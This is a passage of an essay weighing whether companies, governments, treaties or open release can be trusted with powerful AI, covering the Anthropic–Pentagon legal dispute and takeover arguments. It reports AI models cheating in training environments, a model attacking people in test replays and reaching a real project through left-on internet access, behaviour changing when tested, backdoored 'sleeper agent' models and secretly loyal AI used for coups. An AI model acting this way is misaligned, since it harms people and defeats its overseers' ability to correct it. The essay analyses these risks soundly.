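The institute's leaders warned the British prime minister about this in a letter published on 30 November. Inc. Russia reports that they had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control more powerful systems. To show how quickly AI is taking over AI research, they wrote that Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If models write more code than people can check, companies will have to use other models to check it, and any mistakes those models miss could affect the next generation of models.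 The leaders admitted that they were guessing how fast this would happen.

Some people inside the companies have similar doubts. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem* describes OpenAI and Anthropic employees who fear that their most advanced models may never be safe enough to release. The article retells an Axios report based on more than 20 sources. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because of unwanted behaviour. An internal review later found problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including opportunities to cheat.

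All this supports the second premise fairly well for the methods developers have today. It doesn't show that the problem can't be solved.

### Why good motives may not help

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think that nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like current methods. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

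1. Engineers don't write an AI's aims. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, and nobody can read its aims from the numbers.
2. Many different aims would produce the same good behaviour in training, so the developer can't choose which of them the model ends up with.
3. An AI far more capable than people would pursue its own aims, and almost any aims would leave little room for human beings.
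4. Developers would get only one attempt, because an AI that was able to overpower them would not let them correct it.

None of these steps depends on the developer's intentions. A kind founder and a greedy one would use the same training methods and get the same result, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares care so little about who builds powerful AI first.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the second step with an analogy to evolution. Evolution selected human beings for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. The usual objection is that developers, unlike evolution, can test a model at every stage and retrain it. The fourth step assumes a fairly sudden jump in ability. If abilities grow gradually, developers could learn from mistakes with weak models how to handle stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply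 that lessons from a model that can't overpower its makers may not carry over to one that can, because that is the difference that matters.

The Mythos 5 case supports a narrower claim than theirs. Anthropic's training produced conduct that Anthropic did not want, but the model seems to have been trying to finish its assigned task rather than gain power. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but those models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would hold outside a test.

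Even if the whole argument is right, good motives would help in one way, because a developer who cared about other people and believed Yudkowsky and Soares would stop building powerful AI.

### How AI could make a coup easier

If somebody solved the technical problem of building a powerful AI that reliably did what it was told, the third premise would matter more, because the AI would also follow orders to seize power.

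*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fire, officials to process orders, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting. If AI systems did this work, a leader could lose the cooperation of nearly everyone and still keep control.

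The paper describes three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to that leader alone. A head of state could do this with formal authority over the armed forces and a claim of military urgency.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who controls an AI's training makes it serve them in secret. The AI passes every test, gets a job in the army or the civil service, and acts only when the time comes. If AI systems do most of the research, they could build the same loyalty into their successors without many people knowing.
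- **Exclusive access.** A small group gets sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Heads of state have the best opportunity for open loyalty, because they already command an army. Company heads have the best opportunity for the other two, because they control training and their staff use a new model before anyone outside knows it exists. A chief executive has no soldiers, but wouldn't need any if the government later bought military AI that secretly served the company. The paper therefore treats both as threats, and handing powerful AI from one to the other doesn't remove the danger.

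Part of this is speculative, since nobody has staged a coup with AI and armies would first have to give machines a great deal of control. But the technique behind secret loyalty already works on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, describe training models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. They report that standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

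Davidson and colleagues also show why autonomous weapons are a political as well as a technical question. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself cannot refuse an order the way the KGB unit did unless someone has designed it to. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over who gets to decide that.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their agreements with Anthropic always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't enforce these contractual limits technically and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

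In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.

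Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, giving a different reason for each limit. He argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law is out of date because the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

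The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, the two limits would have hardly restricted it. But the department objected to a supplier having any say. *Judge blocks Pentagon's effort to 'punish' Anthropic* (Gold and Cole, 2026) reports that Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power", and that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, worried about a company's "policy preference" being built into the model.

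The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument on its side. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, so a company that decides which lawful operations the military may carry out has put a public decision in private hands. Writing for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of vital technology reserving control over lawful uses of it.

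Anthropic could answer that it was declining this business. It repeatedly told the Pentagon that it would help with the move to another supplier. It never claimed a veto over particular operations, only over two categories that the Pentagon had accepted in earlier agreements.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Until then the government had used this label only for companies it connected to foreign adversaries. The government issued formal designations under two laws in early March, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

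| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Law behind the designation | A narrower procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
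| Was Anthropic a "risk"? | No | Yes, and the law requires no bad motive |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government could no longer support its case against Anthropic. The government had claimed that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after delivery, but dropped the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company, partly because of what the company had told the press. Lin also noted that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger, and later discussed using its Mythos model for sensitive work.

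The appeals court interpreted the law in its case more broadly. Under its reading, a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it doesn't work when needed, and Anthropic shapes Claude whenever it trains a new version. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

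The majority's reading could apply broadly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would also be a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

Both rulings remain in effect, so only the designation under the 2018 law stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit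 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its switch from Anthropic to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Anthropic's refusal lost it a customer and may have changed very little about what the military can do with AI.

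Someone who distrusts every developer can accept both sides' descriptions of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. People who side with the Pentagon see a company overruling an elected government, while Anthropic's supporters see a government misusing a security law against a supplier that said no.

### What counted as lawful in 2013

The phrase "all lawful uses" is reassuring only if the public knows what the government considers lawful. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of nearly all calls on major American phone networks. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

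A secret court had approved the programme, accepting the government's reading of an anti-terrorism law. Most Americans could not have known about that reading. Three months before the leak, a senator asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly."

A federal oversight board concluded in 2014 that the law did not authorise the programme, and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the programme was illegal, and Congress ended it that year. The checks eventually worked, as they did with Meta, but they started with a leak by someone the government then charged with espionage. By then the programme had been running under the surveillance court's secret approval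 since 2006.

The NSA had to rely on a limited number of analysts to make sense of its records. Powerful AI would remove that limit, as Amodei argues about data the government can already buy.

Oversight of military technology has not obviously become more open since. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel that advises the Pentagon on future weapons. One of its leaders is Elon Musk, who also runs a frontier developer. In November a judge described the panel's work as "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records but has not yet decided whether the secrecy is illegal.

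### A state or multinational project

Some people who distrust companies want a government to build powerful AI instead. A state project doesn't need revenue, so it could keep a dangerous model unreleased for years. It could use security clearances and counterintelligence to guard against spies. And if it replaced several competing companies, it would end the domestic race between them.

These advantages depend on what the government wants. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended racing to artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A project with that purpose would move the race from companies to countries. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left on grounds of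 conscience, but the rest of the project continued.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed replacing competing companies with a single state project. They were unsure whether a single project would weaken the race with China or improve security, but they expected it to concentrate power. Unlike each of several companies, it would have no domestic rivals that could expose it or match its abilities.

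A multinational project would deal with part of that objection. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one secure institution, run jointly by its member countries, be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. No president could direct it alone, and members would have less reason to race each other. But every major power would have to join and stay. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because America would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

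Members might also cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat for more than a decade. No company in this history hid a fatal accident so completely for so long, and no customer, shareholder or court could hold the laboratory accountable.

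### The same model in a government laboratory

If a company hands a powerful model to a government laboratory and deletes its own copy, the model's weights don't change, so its hidden flaws remain. A model that attacked real people in 83% of replays at the company would do so in 83% of the same replays at the laboratory. The laboratory may understand the model less well than the company did, unless the engineers who trained it move too.

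Public developers would not necessarily contain AI better than companies do. Mythos 5 reached a real software project during a test in which a government institute had left internet access on. Government laboratories can have better physical security than companies, but governments also have sensitive material stolen. In 2017 hackers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and within weeks other criminals had used one of them in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

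A public laboratory would face no pressure for revenue, and nobody there would lose a bonus if the model stayed unreleased. Pressure from rivals might continue in another form if officials believed another country was about to catch up.

If a government, rather than a company, developed powerful AI, the danger of someone using it to seize power would probably grow. A government already runs the army, the police and the tax office, while a company would first have to get its model into them. Outsiders would also see less. A company can be sued, its employees can talk to regulators, and it has to warn investors about serious risks, but a classified project can hide its failures from nearly everyone. Even if people found out that the project had harmed them, American law often protects the government from lawsuits over officials' policy decisions.

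Moving a powerful model from a company to a government reduces the commercial pressure to rush, does little or nothing to prevent accidents, and makes abuse of power harder to stop. The trade-off would change if the company's chief executive answered to nobody, or if the government had an independent legislature and a free press. But someone who mainly fears that the model can't be controlled has little reason to care who owns it.

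### Forbidding it

One conclusion from the premises is that nobody should build the most powerful AI for now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

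Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would put powerful AI chips under monitoring, with a suggested threshold of only about eight of the best chips of 2024. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* adds a reason for stopping that would apply even if the technical problem were solved: nobody has a good plan for what to do with a superintelligence that obeys us, and there would be strong pressure to hand it control of the future.

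On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about AI. Private plaintiffs under that law normally have to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm is a future catastrophe. A victory would also bind only the companies sued, not Chinese developers or the Pentagon.

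Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that the America First Policy Institute used the same kind of evidence for the opposite purpose when it supported the Pentagon against Anthropic. A company that speaks frankly about the dangers of AI now risks having both its critics and its government quote its words against it in court. This is regrettable, because it would be worse if companies said nothing about those dangers.

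People who distrust governments would have to rely on them to enforce a ban, and governments might exempt their own laboratories, as the Soviet Union did. But a ban requires less trust than a state project, because inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use, while nobody has a comparable way to check that a superintelligence is safe. A ban would also delay any medical and scientific benefits, which would come too late for people who die in the meantime.

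### Giving it to everyone

Others conclude that if nobody can be trusted with sole control of powerful AI, it should be available to everyone. Mark Zuckerberg's *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) argued that releasing model weights keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, and that large institutions using open models could keep small groups of bad actors in check. Anyone can study such a model, and its developer can't take away a customer's copy or secretly change how it behaves.

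Releasing models openly addresses the fear of unchecked power, but it is a poor answer to the fear of irreversible harm, because nobody can recall a released model and users can strip out its safeguards. If 10 million people downloaded a model that made it easy to start a pandemic, and one in 5 million of them wanted to start one, there would be two people to stop. Defenders would have the same model, but a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread. Defenders are better placed to protect software, because they can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, as long as people install the fixes.

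Open weights may also spread power less than they seem to. A company with a million chips could run a million copies of a model while a hobbyist ran one. Supporters of open release have interests of their own, which may weaken their commitment to it. A year after his essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

The first premise therefore gives reasons both for and against limiting powerful AI to a few developers. Doing so makes misuse by strangers less likely but gives those few more power. Suppose each developer independently had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. With one developer the risk would be 2%, with ten about 18%, and with 50 about 64%. The figures are invented and real risks would not be independent, but the example shows why people who worry most about accidents dislike spreading powerful AI among more developers.

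### Dividing the power

A more moderate conclusion is that developers may go ahead, but nobody should be able to act alone. James Madison defended the American constitution on these grounds in 1788, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Davidson and colleagues propose that developers build AI that refuses to help with a coup, even if their own chief executive asks, and that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties. They also propose that several institutions have access to the most powerful abilities, and that no single official control all of the military's AI.

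The independence of checks against abuse matters more than their number. Suppose three checks would each miss 20% of attempted abuses. If they worked independently, only 0.8% of attempts would get past all three. If they all relied on the same company documents, or if one president could replace the people running them, the figure might be close to 20%.

The Pentagon dispute shows how one such check can fail, because a supplier's refusal limits a government only if other suppliers refuse too. Hegseth correctly told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If all of them had kept the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to build its own model or persuade Congress, in public, to compel them. But an agreement among suppliers to refuse would raise antitrust problems much like those of an agreement to pause. Congress could solve this by writing the limits into law, which would also answer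 the complaint that a private company shouldn't be setting them.

Dividing power protects against bad motives much better than against incompetence, because a company, a regulator and a court may all approve a model that none of them understands. Appeals judges made a similar point about Claude at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of them, Neomi Rao, called the model a "fundamental black box".

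### If someone will build it anyway

The main objection to universal distrust is that it doesn't help anyone decide whom to trust more. If somebody is going to build powerful AI whatever we think, refusing to trust anyone leaves the work to whoever cares least about being trusted. Anthropic's founders reasoned in much this way when they started a company to build a technology they considered dangerous.

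This is a good objection to someone who refuses to compare developers. A 30% chance of disaster is terrible, but it is better than 40%. Someone can accept the argument and still prefer a company that admits evaluators to one that doesn't, or a democracy to a dictatorship, while thinking that neither should have the technology yet.

The comparison can also mislead if it ignores time. Suppose a careless company would finish in 2036, with a 40% chance of disaster if we leave out safety research done after 2032. A careful company enters, speeds up the field, and finishes in 2032 with a 30% chance. If the four extra years of research would have cut the careless company's risk to 25%, the careful company has raised the risk by five points. Race models treat new competitors as a danger for related reasons. The careful company would have to show both that it is safer than its rivals and that its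 presence doesn't hurry them much, and the second claim is much harder to check.

Whether someone will build powerful AI anyway depends partly on how many people believe that someone will, since racing makes rivals race too. An agreement among today's leaders would not bind those far behind forever, but they could not easily catch up in secret. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips. For the next few years, the governments that control those supplies could probably stop nearly anyone from training a frontier model. This would get harder as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for training, so a decision to wait would have to come fairly soon to be of much use.
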